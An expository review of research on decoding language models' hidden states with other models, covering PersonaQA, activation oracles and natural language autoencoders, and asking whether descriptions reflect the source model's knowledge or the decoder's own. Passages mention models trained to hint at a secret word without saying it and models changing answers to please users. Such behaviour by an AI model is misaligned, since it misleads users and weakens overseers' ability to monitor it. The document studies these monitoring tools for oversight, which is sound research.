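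Almost all the questions in the soft-token experiments have answers that appear in the source text, as "France" does in the sentence about Bacqueville. A decoder given the text itself would answer most of them easily. A high score shows that the hidden state preserved the text and that the decoder could recover it. That is impressive for a single vector, but the questions don't test what the source model had learned about Bacqueville before it processed the sentence.

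Feature descriptions give more information about the source model, because they identify which texts activate a particular direction inside it. But they don't include the facts the model has stored. A model that has stored the wrong birth year for Diana may still have a feature that responds to mentions of her, and the correct description of that feature would be the same if the stored year were right.

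So none of these experiments tests a larger decoder on cases where its own knowledge would lead it to the wrong answer. Such a test needs a source model that has learned something the decoder hasn't, such as facts about the invented people in the PersonaQA dataset, or something that contradicts what the decoder has learned.

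## When the description reflects what the decoder knows

Li and colleagues created PersonaQA because the usual tests can't show which model supplied a fact. In those tests, the source model processes a text that mentions a real country, athlete or product, and the decoder has to name the country's currency, the athlete's sport or the product's maker. Both models have usually learned the answer, so a correct reply could come from either.

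They first measured how well a model could answer these questions without any hidden states. They used about 3,600 examples in six categories, with the same 8B model as source and decoder. In untrained decoding, the decoder received the hidden state at one token, as in *Patchscopes*. In trained decoding, they fine-tuned the decoder on LatentQA, a dataset of questions and answers about hidden states, and then gave it the states at every token of the text. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in its first 20 tokens.

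### Answering from the text alone

For the text-only baseline, Li and colleagues gave the model the text and the question as an ordinary prompt. The table shows average accuracy across the six categories.

| Model | Untrained decoding | Trained decoding | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

With Llama, trained decoding beat the baseline on athletes' sports and positions but lost to it by a wider margin on the countries that dishes come from. On average, the hidden states gave no advantage over the text.

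If a model can answer the questions equally well without the hidden states, a high score on those questions doesn't show that a decoder got source-specific information from the hidden states. The decoder may still have used what the source model recalled, because two copies of one model tend to give the same answer whether the decoder reads it from the hidden states or recalls it itself. A larger decoder will usually also score higher from the text alone, so the text-only baseline has to come from the larger model.

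The averages for untrained decoding are also unstable. Llama's average rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when the researchers ran the same evaluation sequentially instead of in parallel on several GPUs.

### Turning hidden states back into text

A decoder could reach the right answer by recovering the text from the hidden states and then answering from that text. To test whether enough of the text survives, Li and colleagues trained separate models on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct the text from Llama's layer-15 states, a process called inversion. They then gave the reconstruction and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama, without the hidden states.

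With the states at every token, the reconstructions were nearly word for word, and Llama's answers averaged 0.64, the same as with trained decoding. The reconstructions were loose when only the last token's state was used. For example, one replaced Pizza Hut Park with the Emirates Stadium in the phrase "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005". Both are soccer stadiums, so a question about the sport would still get the right answer.

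Answers from the better set of loose reconstructions averaged 0.31. Untrained decoding scored 0.38, but it had 32 attempts for each hidden state, one per target layer, and a single correct attempt was enough. With the layer-15 state and one target layer, it scored 0.10.

So inversion could account for all of the trained decoder's average score and much of the untrained decoder's. That doesn't prove that decoders rely on inversion, since a decoder might use a recalled fact directly even when the text is recoverable.

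Zhao and colleagues deliberately use the same two steps. Their decoder reconstructs the text, and a separate model then answers questions. A reader can therefore check whether a fact was in the reconstruction or the answering model added it. The drawback is that the decoder learns to recover the input, which the researcher already has.

### From Llama to Ministral

Li and colleagues also tried decoding across model families, with Llama as the source and Ministral as the decoder. They fitted an affine map between the two models for untrained decoding, and fine-tuned Ministral directly on Llama's states for trained decoding.

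Trained decoding fell from about 0.6 to 0.08. Untrained decoding fell only from 0.12 to 0.08, but this test used a single pair of layers, where even Llama decoding its own states did badly. The untrained comparison is therefore weak evidence about the effect of changing model family.

Some coarse information did transfer. When the source text called for a creative, visual style, Ministral described the style as creative and artistic. But for a text about paella and the Balearic Islands, it gave Japan as the country of origin.

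Li and colleagues say that inadequate training may explain the failure, and later work supports this. The decoders in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* had a much larger map and far more training, and they used another model family's states to answer questions almost as well as self-decoding did. The failure is still useful because it shows that Ministral kept writing fluent, specific answers when it was getting almost nothing usable from Llama.

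### Facts about invented people

PersonaQA gives the source model facts that the decoder has never seen. Li and colleagues invented 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Language models wrote 500 biographies and interviews about each person, and the researchers fine-tuned only the source model on these texts. The source model then reads only "My name is" and a name, and the decoder has to complete a phrase such as "The favorite sport of x".

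PersonaQA has three versions. In the basic one, the facts fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. PersonaQA-Shuffled keeps the names but gives each one facts taken from other people, so Aziz comes from France and likes skiing. In PersonaQA-Fantasy, the names and most of the facts are made up; for example, Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

| Version | Text only | Untrained decoding | Trained decoding |
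|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

These are averages over the six attributes, with Llama as both source and decoder. Trained decoding appears to work in the basic version, but it loses nearly all of its accuracy when the facts are shuffled so that they no longer match the names, even though the source model was trained just as much on the shuffled facts.

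Li and colleagues also compared the decoder's answers for the source model trained on the shuffled facts with the original facts. The trained decoder named the original country for 94% of the people and the shuffled country for 3%. It had evidently recovered enough of each name to guess a typical country, and the source model's training had almost no influence on the answer.

The zeros on the Fantasy version are harder to interpret. The source model had learned the material, since it recalled between 50% and 92% of the facts when prompted, depending on the attribute. But it may not recall a favourite sport while processing "My name is Gravos Brixuna", in which case the hidden state contains no sport. Even if the state did represent Zephyrball, the decoder would have to spell a word absent from its training data. A score of zero could reflect either problem, or a decoder that relies on facts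 from its own training. The Shuffled version avoids the spelling problem because all its answers are ordinary words.

Untrained decoding still scored 0.24 for sports and 0.27 for board games on the Shuffled version. To see whether this was luck, Li and colleagues also gave a text-only model 32 attempts per question, and it scored 0.19 on both. Most of the apparent success therefore came from the number of attempts, since there are only a limited number of popular sports to guess.

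The wording of the target prompt can also supply an answer. In one test on the earlier factual questions, the source text mentioned New Zealand's fifty-cent coin, but the prompt stated that the currency must be the shekel. The trained decoder answered that it was "indeed the Shekel". When the prompt instead offered the forint as a tentative guess, the decoder corrected it to the New Zealand dollar.

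### A decoder that has learned more than its source

In those experiments, the source model had learned more than the decoder. Li and colleagues also tested the reverse, which is their closest experiment to pairing a small source model with a better-informed decoder.

They made a larger Fantasy dataset with 200 people but at most ten possible answers for each attribute. They fine-tuned a decoder on texts about 160 of these people and, for trained decoding, also trained it on LatentQA. They then paired it with two source models. One had learned the facts about all 200 people, and the other, ordinary Llama, had learned none of them. If the decoder reported only what the source model had learned, it should score about zero with ordinary Llama.

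| Attribute | Untrained, informed source | Untrained, ordinary Llama | Trained, informed source | Trained, ordinary Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Food | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Drink | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Music genre | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Sport | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Board game | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

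The averages are nearly equal, and slightly higher for the source model that had learned nothing about these people. Li and colleagues conclude that the decoder outputs facts it has learned itself, whether or not the source model has learned them.

That conclusion is plausible, but these numbers are weaker evidence for it than they look. With at most ten possible answers, guessing works well. Suppose there are exactly ten and they are equally common. A single guess is then right 10% of the time. Untrained decoding gets 32 attempts, and if these were independent random guesses, at least one would be right

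1 − 0.9³² ≈ 97%

of the time. Real attempts repeat themselves, but the decoder needs to produce only three or four different answers across its 32 attempts to score 0.35. Its fine-tuning texts had taught it the list of possible answers, so it could do that without knowing anything about the person in question.

Trained decoding gives one answer per hidden-state input, so it doesn't have this advantage. Its averages of 0.24 and 0.27 are well above 0.10. But if a quarter of the people share one favourite food, a decoder that always names that food scores 0.25. Li and colleagues don't report how common each answer was. They trained a simple classifier to predict the attributes from the informed source model's states, and it averaged 0.25 on people left out of its training, about the same as the decoder. The classifier could have used information in the states or just guessed the most common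 answers.

The comparison also depends on which people were in the test. For the test with the informed source model, Li and colleagues used the 40 people whose biographies the decoder had not seen. The decoder can't have stored those people's facts, so any accuracy beyond guessing must come from the source model. Li and colleagues don't say whether the test with ordinary Llama used the same 40 people, the other 160 or both.

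If they tested the same 40, neither model had learned the facts, and the scores with ordinary Llama measure guessing. In that case the informed source model did no better than guessing, so the decoder read almost nothing from it, but there is also no sign that the decoder inserted stored facts. If they tested the 160, the decoder could have recovered a name and added the facts it had learned about that person, which is the failure Li and colleagues describe. But the two columns would then cover different people, and their scores could be close by coincidence, with the source model's facts raising one and the decoder's facts raising the other.

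The decoder's results for countries seem to favour the second possibility, but countries may just be harder to guess. Before its training on hidden states, the decoder recalled only 14% of the countries it had studied, compared with at least 66% for every other attribute, and country is also its worst attribute with ordinary Llama. In untrained decoding, however, country is also the worst attribute with the informed source model, where the decoder had not studied the people.

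The 94% result from the Shuffled version is much better evidence that a decoder substitutes its own associations, because the two possible answers differ there and the decoder gave the one that contradicted the source model's training.

### Two further tests

In another experiment on the Shuffled facts, Li and colleagues used an entity-description prompt and avoided the 32 attempts by using one target layer for each source layer. They reported accuracy for the first ten layers, averaged over the six attributes.

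| Source model | Decoder | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama | Ordinary Llama | 0.01–0.03 |
| Trained on the shuffled facts | Ordinary Llama | 0.02–0.03 |
| Trained on the shuffled facts | Trained on the shuffled facts | 0.19–0.35 |

Teaching the facts to both the source model and the decoder made a large difference, while teaching them to the source model alone made almost none. The table has no row for ordinary Llama with a decoder that has learned the facts, so it doesn't show whether the source model needs to have learned them too. According to the paper's text, that pairing scored about the same as ordinary Llama with itself, but the table and its caption give the opposite pairing. If the text were right, the result would count against the claim that the decoder supplies the facts, because a decoder that had learned them would have failed without a source model that had learned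 them too.

In another test, the source model read a list of attributes ending in "Their name is", and the decoder had to name the person. The source model had learned the shuffled facts, and the decoder had learned the unshuffled ones. The decoder never produced a correct full name, but its rate of partly correct names rose from 3% at layer 20 to 14% at layer 31. When the source model had also learned the unshuffled facts, the rate was zero.

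Li and colleagues attribute the rise to the models' shared parameters and to the source model being about to output the first name. That seems right, but the rise is still a small success for decoding. The name was not in the text, and the decoder had learned to associate those attributes with other people, so the information must have come from the source model's state. The logit lens could probably have shown the same information, as Li and colleagues point out.

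### What carries over to a larger decoder

Every model in the PersonaQA experiments has about 8 billion parameters, and the source and decoder started from the same model or close variants of it. The decoder's extra knowledge was a few hundred invented facts. A larger decoder has much broader extra knowledge, acquired throughout its training. Li and colleagues leave open whether descriptions become more or less faithful as models grow.

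The error arises in the same way whatever the decoder's size, though. It requires a state that identifies the subject and a decoder that has stored facts about that subject. Larger decoders have such facts more often, and they also have more general associations to draw on, like the one between a name and a country.

The accuracy figures don't carry over to questions about real people. Those questions have far more than ten possible answers, so blind guessing would add less to accuracy. A larger decoder also needs a map, and errors in the map can make the decoder recover the wrong name and then give true facts about someone else.

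The decoder's own answers lower the score in PersonaQA-Shuffled, where they are nearly always wrong, but raise it for real people, where a larger model is usually right. Suppose a small model has learned the answers to 60% of a set of questions and a larger decoder has learned 90%. If the decoder identifies every subject and always answers from its own weights, it gets 90% right. On 30% to 40% of the questions, it gives a correct answer that the small model never learned. Taking the descriptions as a record of the small model's knowledge would overestimate that knowledge by half.

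### Recovering facts that only the source has learned

Karvonen and colleagues found that a decoder can sometimes report facts that only the source model has learned. Their decoders, called activation oracles, train on about a million examples, a broader mixture than LatentQA alone. Roughly 600,000 ask the decoder to predict the words before or after the tokens whose states it receives. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions about texts, and 64,000 are questions about the instructions given to a chat model. All the hidden states used in training come from the original model. The researchers then apply the decoder, without further training, to a copy of that model that has learned new facts.

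The evaluation used a new Shuffled version of PersonaQA, with 100 people and 500 texts about each, because the original was not public. The source model reads "My name is" and a name. The decoder gets the source model's hidden states at every token, along with an open question, such as what the person's favourite food is. For the open-weight models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full mixture. Accuracy was 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, but the broader training mixture made no clear difference for that model.

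Guessing is a much smaller problem here. A given answer often belongs to only three to five of the 100 people, so always giving the same answer would score about 3–5%. The untrained decoder scores near that level, and the trained one scores well above it. With 600 questions per model, a score of 14% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The decoder's associations with a name can't easily explain the gain either, because the shuffling gave each person someone else's facts. At least some of the correct answers must have come from the source model.

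The accuracy is still low. The source models answered more than 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly, so the decoders recovered less than a fifth of what the source models could state. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the facts are not robustly present in the hidden states, because the source models' accuracy fell to about 55% when the same questions required a yes or no answer. The Qwen and Llama decoders did better than the source models on this yes-or-no version.

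The researchers also tested 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The decoder named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In later work, Bauer and colleagues reduced errors on this kind of task by asking for ten answers and keeping one only if at least eight agreed. Accuracy rose from 47% to 94%, but the rule kept only 19% of the cases. Requiring agreement helps against random guesses, but it would not help much when a decoder consistently gives the same fact from its own weights.

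*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes three tests in which recovering the nearby text can't help, and these decoders scored at or near chance on all of them. Given hidden states from an arithmetic problem, for example, a decoder produced the same few numbers whatever the problem was.

In another test, the decoder had to say whether a model had changed its answer to please the user. Bauer and colleagues think poor results on this kind of task partly reflect the scoring. Karvonen and colleagues' original Qwen decoder tended to say "No" whatever the question, and its accuracy was 50%. But when Bauer and colleagues compared the probabilities it assigned to "Yes" and "No", it ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 83% of the time. The hidden state had affected these probabilities, but not enough to change the decoder's answer.

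This is a favourable case for decoding because the decoder and the source model share their original weights. Fine-tuning changes the source model only slightly, so a direction that represented pizza before the change probably still does, and the decoder can interpret it without a map. A larger decoder needs a map from the small model's hidden states to its own, and fitting that map by least squares can average away distinctions found only in the small model.

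The decoder also had no stored facts about these people that could conflict with the source model's. It might have associated a name with a country, but it had never been trained on a biography of the person. When the subject is real, a larger decoder has often stored the fact in question. The PersonaQA results of Karvonen and colleagues show that a decoder can report what only the source model has learned, but not which answer it gives when its own weights hold a different one.

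### Separating the two runs

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, gives a formal way to describe these two origins. Let π be one run of the source model, including its weights, its input and everything it computes. Let A(π) be the set of statements that are true of that run. A hidden state h settles a statement only if the statement is true of every run that could have produced h:

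A(h) = ⋂ {A(π′) : π′ produces h}.

The input text also determines whether some statements are true. Source-specific information consists of the statements whose truth can be determined from the hidden state but not from the text.

The small model has stored 1951 as Diana's year of birth. Anyone can check the claim "the text names Diana" by reading the text. The claim "the model recalled 1951" may be true of the run, but the hidden state establishes it only if every run that could produce that state includes the recall. If the state encodes only Diana's identity, even a perfect decoder can't recover the year from it, and a decoder that wrote 1951 would be right about the source model by luck.

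The decoder has its own weights and does its own run. If it writes 1961, then "the model recalled 1961" is true of the decoder's run but false of the source model's. Denamganaï describes the findings of Li and colleagues as descriptions that draw on the decoder's run instead of the source model's. Karvonen and colleagues recovered facts and secret words that could be determined from the source model's state but not from the text.

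Under this strict definition, a state that made 1951 very likely but didn't guarantee it would settle nothing about the year, although a researcher would still want to know about it. Most evidence from hidden states is probably of this kind.

Denamganaï also tested how well one automatic score detects a single false statement. The score comes from a natural language autoencoder, in which one model describes a hidden state and another reconstructs the state from the description. It measures how closely the reconstruction matches the original state. The right description scored higher than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But it scored higher than a copy of itself with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", only 60% of the time, with a standard error of 7 points and chance at 50%.

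The test covered one released system and assumed that the original descriptions were true. All the altered claims concerned the text of the conversation, which should be the easy case. Unlike similarity to Wikipedia, this score uses the source model's hidden state. Yet changing one claim moved the reconstruction only 0.06 degrees further from that state on average, compared with about 24 degrees for substituting a description of another conversation. A decoder that replaced 1951 with 1961 and got everything else right would probably lose almost nothing on this score.

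## Tests that separate the source's information from the decoder's knowledge

Suppose Vicuna 13B describes one of Vicuna 7B's hidden states and writes that Diana was born in 1961. To find out which model supplied the year, a researcher can change one part of the experiment at a time and see whether the year changes. A decoder that takes every date from its own weights can still easily pass some of these tests.

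### Removing, swapping and scrambling the state

The simplest control leaves out the source's hidden state. The decoder runs on the same target prompt, but the placeholder keeps its ordinary state or receives an average of many states. If the decoder still writes 1961, the year came from the prompt or the decoder's training. This control matters most for trained decoders, since the fine-tuned decoder in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* could answer many questions about tone and topic without any soft tokens. But nearly every decoder will fail a question about one person's birth year without the source's hidden state, because nothing in the prompt identifies the person.

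A finer version removes only part of the vector. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) combines the states of words from an analogy into one vector and checks whether the description mentions the word that completes the analogy. A decoder might guess that word from the third word alone, so the paper also describes the third word's state by itself and reports separate results for the analogies where that description never mentions the answer.

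In the mismatched-state control, the decoder receives a real hidden state from a different text. This tests whether the decoder gives the same answer to any realistic vector. Zhao and colleagues checked for the simplest form of this failure by counting reconstructions that were identical to another text's reconstruction. These made up at most 0.4% of reconstructions in any version of their system.

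How much a mismatch shows depends on how different the other text is. Replacing Diana's state with one from a recipe will change the description even if the states carry nothing but the topic. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, used closely related texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A separate language model, the judge, sees only a description and has to work out who lent the book. The score is

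log [p(right answer | matching description) / p(right answer | description of the other text)].

A description that says only that a book was lent scores zero. The average score for their decoders began at 0.6–1.1, depending on the model, and rose to 1.2–2.4 within the first few hundred training steps. At 2.4, the judge typically gives the right answer about 11 times as much probability with the matching description as with the mismatched one. The score can rise partly because mismatched descriptions mislead the judge more, so they report that part of the increase separately.

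A random map tests whether the fitted map matters. The researcher replaces the fitted matrix with random numbers and rescales the result to the usual length. An untrained decoder should then produce nonsense. If it doesn't, it wasn't using the direction of the vector. With a trained decoder, the researcher has to swap in the random map after training, because a random matrix from 4,096 to 5,120 dimensions almost certainly keeps all the information in the state, and the decoder can learn to read the result. Fitting the map on shuffled pairs of states can't replace this test, because the covariances between the two models' states would be close to zero. The map would then return the larger model's average state for every text, which repeats the no-state control.

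The opposite control keeps the fitted map and sends random vectors through it. *VERS* uses this control in a steering experiment, which takes a direction that makes Qwen3-1.7B recheck its answers less often and maps it to three larger Qwen3 models. The mapped direction shortened their solutions to maths problems by 30–35%. Random directions sent through the same maps made the output slightly longer, so the maps alone didn't produce the effect.

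### Giving the larger model the same text

The text-only baseline would give Vicuna 13B the words "Diana, Princess of Wales" instead of Vicuna 7B's hidden state. If Vicuna 13B writes 1961 just as often from the words, then its description of the hidden state is no evidence that the state contained the year. Bauer and colleagues call the need to control for recovered text the main difficulty in evaluating decoders.

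Hidden states can beat this baseline. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period when a book was written, and the native language of someone writing an essay in English. Qwen saw either the text or descriptions of four to eight of its own hidden states, written by a trained copy of Qwen. They tried 32 wordings of each question, and Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for nearly all of them. So the descriptions contained information that Qwen couldn't report when asked the same question about the text.

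Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than Qwen, was far more accurate at recognising a writer's native language from the text alone. If a researcher decoded Qwen's states with Opus but used Qwen's text-only score as the baseline, Opus's skill at the task could be mistaken for hidden knowledge in Qwen.

The text-only baseline gives the decoder every word, whereas a mapped state is a single vector. A fairer comparison is to run the larger model on the source text, take its own hidden state at the target layer, and insert that into the target prompt. If this produces the same description as the small model's mapped state, the description contains nothing specific to the small model. Such a match is hard to interpret because the two models may have learned the same fact, and because least squares fits the map to make the two vectors as similar as possible. A difference, such as 1951 in one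 description and 1961 in the other, must come from the small model's state or from an error in the map.

### A linear probe on the source model

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains directly on the source model's hidden states. It doesn't use the decoder, so the larger model's knowledge can't enter the calculation. For a yes-or-no question, the probe computes w · h + c, where h is the hidden state and the researcher fits the weights w and the constant c during training. A positive result means yes.

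To test for birth years, a researcher could ask the small model when each of 2,000 people was born and label each person by whether the answer was before or after 1950. The researcher would then train the probe on half of the people and test it on the rest. The labels should come from the small model's own answers because, with labels from Wikipedia, the probe would learn to predict the truth, and the small model's mistakes would count as noise.

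A successful probe shows that a linear function can extract the information from the states, but not that the decoder used it. The probe might also rely on the name itself, since first names go in and out of fashion, so it needs to be compared with a classifier that is given only the input's token vectors, like the one Singh and colleagues used. And a probe can detect only the property it was trained to predict, whereas people use descriptions when they don't yet know what to look for.

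Probes are still a useful check because they often extract more than descriptions do. Denamganaï cites a decoder that Chalnev trained. Its descriptions identified the right hidden state among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same states more accurately than the decoder did. A description can therefore identify a state and still omit properties that a linear probe can easily extract from that state.

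### Dependence on the state is not dependence on what the source has learned

The source text and the small model's weights determine the hidden state. The hidden state and the decoder's weights determine the description. A description can depend heavily on the hidden state merely because the state identifies the text. To test whether the description depends on what the small model has learned, one has to keep the text fixed and change the small model.

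The table compares two hypothetical decoders. One recovers only the name from the state and adds the year from its own weights. The other reads the year from the state when the state contains one. Both models have learned that Diana was born in 1961 and Will Smith in 1968.

| What the decoder receives | Recovers only the name | Reads the year |
|---|---|---|
| Diana's state, mapped | 1961 | 1961 |
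| No state | a guess | a guess |
| Will Smith's state, mapped | 1968 | 1968 |
| Diana's state through a random map | nonsense | nonsense |
| Diana's name as text | 1961 | 1961 |
| The larger model's own state for Diana | 1961 | 1961 |
| Diana's state after retraining the small model to answer 1951 | 1961 | 1951 |

Only the last row distinguishes them. A researcher who ran only the no-state, mismatched-state and random-map controls could correctly report that the output depends on the hidden state and still be wrong about where the year came from.

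### Sorting facts by which model has learned them

Retraining a model for every fact is impractical, but a researcher can sort a large set of facts by whether each model has learned them. The percentages below are invented and show how often the description contains the correct fact, with 100 facts in each cell.

| | Decoder has learned it | Decoder has not |
|---|---|---|
| **Source model has learned it** | 90% | 30% |
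| **Source model has not** | 80% | 5% |

The effect of the source model's knowledge is the difference between the rows, which is 90 − 80 = 10 points when the decoder has learned the fact and 30 − 5 = 25 points when it hasn't, or 17.5 on average. The effect of the decoder's knowledge is the difference between the columns, which is 90 − 30 = 60 points in the top row and 80 − 5 = 75 in the bottom row, or 67.5 on average. In this example, the decoder's knowledge has almost four times the effect of the source model's.

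In the bottom-left cell, the source model lacks the facts, yet 80% of the descriptions contain them, so the decoder must have added them. The top-right cell gives the best evidence of successful reading, because the decoder could only guess the facts, and guesses are right only 5% of the time. With 100 facts per cell, the 25-point gap over guessing would be convincing, since its standard error is about 5 points. The 90% in the top-left cell is the least informative figure, although it looks the most impressive, because either model could have supplied the facts.

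Ordinary test sets consist mostly of cases from the left-hand column, where accuracy falls only from 90% to 80% when the small model hasn't learned the fact. The overall score on such a test is therefore a poor measure of what the small model has learned.

When existing facts are sorted into cells, the cells differ in difficulty, because facts that only the larger model has learned are usually more obscure than facts that both have learned. Researchers can avoid this by inventing people and dividing them at random, then teaching a quarter of them to both models, a quarter to each model alone, and a quarter to neither. The answers should be ordinary words so that the decoder can write them. Li and colleagues, whose PersonaQA experiments filled only some of these cells, also suggest using training cut-off dates, since a new small model could have learned about events that happened after an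 older, larger model finished training.

A low score in the top-right cell still wouldn't prove that the decoder reads hidden states badly, because the small model may not recall the fact while it processes the name. This may have happened in PersonaQA-Fantasy.

### Turning the description back into a hidden state

All these tests need a correct answer for each item. The natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, needs only the hidden state, because its score depends on how well the state can be rebuilt from the description. The decoder writes the description, and a reconstructor rebuilds the state from it. Both start as copies of the source model, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that supplied the state, followed by an affine map.

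Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − m‖²),

where h is the original state, ĥ is the reconstruction and m is the average state. If the states lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. Always returning the average state scores 0, and anything worse than that is negative.

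Training begins with text summaries that another model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote as if listing what a language model would need to predict the next words. The decoder learns to produce such a summary from a hidden state, and the reconstructor learns to produce the hidden state from the summary. At this point the FVE is usually 0.3–0.4. The decoder then writes several descriptions of each state and gets a higher reward for those that let the reconstructor match the state more closely. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions. For three Claude models, the FVE reached 0.6–0.8.

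This may not catch a decoder that adds its own facts, because the reward doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. In early runs without the summaries, the decoder sometimes began producing garbled text while the FVE went up.

### Why a good reconstruction can contain false statements

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests whether a description identifies a state, not whether it describes the state correctly. Suppose a decoder writes "Norwegian skier" whenever the state represents a Danish footballer. The reconstructor trains on these descriptions, so it can learn to reconstruct the state for a Danish footballer very accurately from the false description. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes cases like this, in which changing a false claim makes the reconstruction worse.

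Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from a description tended to hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy for judging whether an individual claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models. They had a language model split each description into separate claims and compare these with the source text, then combined the share of unsupported or contradicted claims with a count of writing defects. This index rose with the FVE, with correlations of 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.96 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.90 for Apertus-v1.5-8B. In four decoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had released, between 76% and 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted. Yet a judge given only the descriptions picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates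 at least 96% of the time.

In one source text, Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that someone's real name was coming up, but it gave three wrong names: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

The 76–93% range overstates how many claims about the model are false. The judge compares each claim with the text, so if the text mentions Diana without a date, a description that includes 1961 counts as unsupported even if the model did recall that year. Recall can't explain the invented names for Jonn Hart.

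The reward can also ignore true information. Lek and colleagues show this for states scaled to length 1, as in the original training. Let μ be the average of all the states that fit a given description. The smallest expected squared error that any reconstructor can achieve is

2 − 2‖μ‖.

Suppose the state is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. Without a description, the best guess is the average, which is zero, and its error is 2. The true description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right also average to zero, so the error is still 2 and the decoder gains nothing by writing it.

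Their remedy gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the state along with the description, and rewards the decoder when the description helps remove the noise. "Horizontal" now helps because it rules out up and down. This reward lowered the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 84% to 72% for Qwen, 78% to 61% for Gemma and 81% to 73% for Apertus, so most claims still failed the check. The descriptions remained about as useful overall.

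Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions can also get less useful as reconstruction improves. In training runs of 500 steps, every measure they tracked improved over the first 100. After that, the reconstruction reward kept rising, but the descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written and which technique Qwen had used on a maths problem. They suggest that information that helps reconstruction more displaces information that helps it little. A decoder could even reconstruct well by repeating the source text word for word.

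Repetition makes it much harder to find out what a small model has learned. The reconstructor starts as a copy of the small model's own layers, so given the words "Diana, Princess of Wales", it can process them much as the small model did and recall the wrong year, 1951, by itself. The reconstruction may then be fully accurate, including the year, even though the description contained only a name.

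A researcher can also intervene on the source model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of Claude Opus 4.6's state partway through a rhyming couplet, changed the planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", and reconstructed a state from both the original and the edited description. When they added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's real state, the model ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This ties the description to the source model's behaviour, but Šekrst and Geld point out that the researchers put the new rhyme into the model along with the vector. The model may therefore have reacted much as if someone had told it to rhyme with "mouse". Similarly, if adding a vector made a small model answer 1951, that would show that the model can use such a direction, but not that its original state contained a year.

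### A 1.7B decoder for larger models

*VERS* includes the most thorough cross-model test of this kind, in which a small decoder decodes states from larger models. Its natural language autoencoder was trained on Qwen3-1.7B and then frozen. One ridge map converts a state from Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-30B-A3B into the small model's space, where the decoder describes it. The reconstructor turns the description into a small-model state, and a second ridge map converts that state back into the larger model's space. The table gives the FVE for 10,000 states from web pages and chats.

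| Route to the larger model's state | 8B | 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Its own state, mapped down, described, reconstructed, mapped up | 0.334 | 0.386 |
| The 1.7B model's state for the same text, described, reconstructed, mapped up | 0.318 | 0.374 |
| The 1.7B model's state, mapped up without a description | 0.437 | 0.500 |
| Its own state, mapped down and up without a description | 0.584 | 0.686 |
| Its own state, but with descriptions shuffled between texts | −0.612 | −0.613 |

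The same autoencoder reached 0.632 on the 1.7B model's own states. Much of the loss on the larger models occurs when the state becomes text, since the maps alone kept 0.584 and 0.686.

The shuffled descriptions gave very poor reconstructions, so the ordinary descriptions depended on the states. This is weak evidence that the decoder needed the larger model's state, because in the second row it received only its own model's state for the same text and the reconstruction was almost as good. Using the larger model's state improved reconstruction by only 0.016 for the 8B model and 0.012 for the 30B model. Nearly everything in the descriptions that helped to reconstruct the larger model's state was therefore available from the small model's state.

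A second test checked whether the descriptions reflect the model they came from. It used about 964 paragraph breaks in worked solutions where the 1.7B model and the larger model had read the same text but differed in how likely they were to begin the next paragraph with doubt, for example with "Wait". If the descriptions reflect their source, the model more likely to express doubt should have the description with more signs of it. Across three measures of those signs, the correlations with the difference in behaviour were 0.09 to 0.19 for the 8B model and 0.07 to 0.12 for the 30B model.

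This is a good design because it keeps the text fixed and varies the model. The correlations are weak but positive, so the descriptions contained a little information specific to the larger model. A linear measure on the mapped states, without using the descriptions, gave 0.38 and 0.17, so the maps preserved more of the difference between the models than the descriptions expressed.

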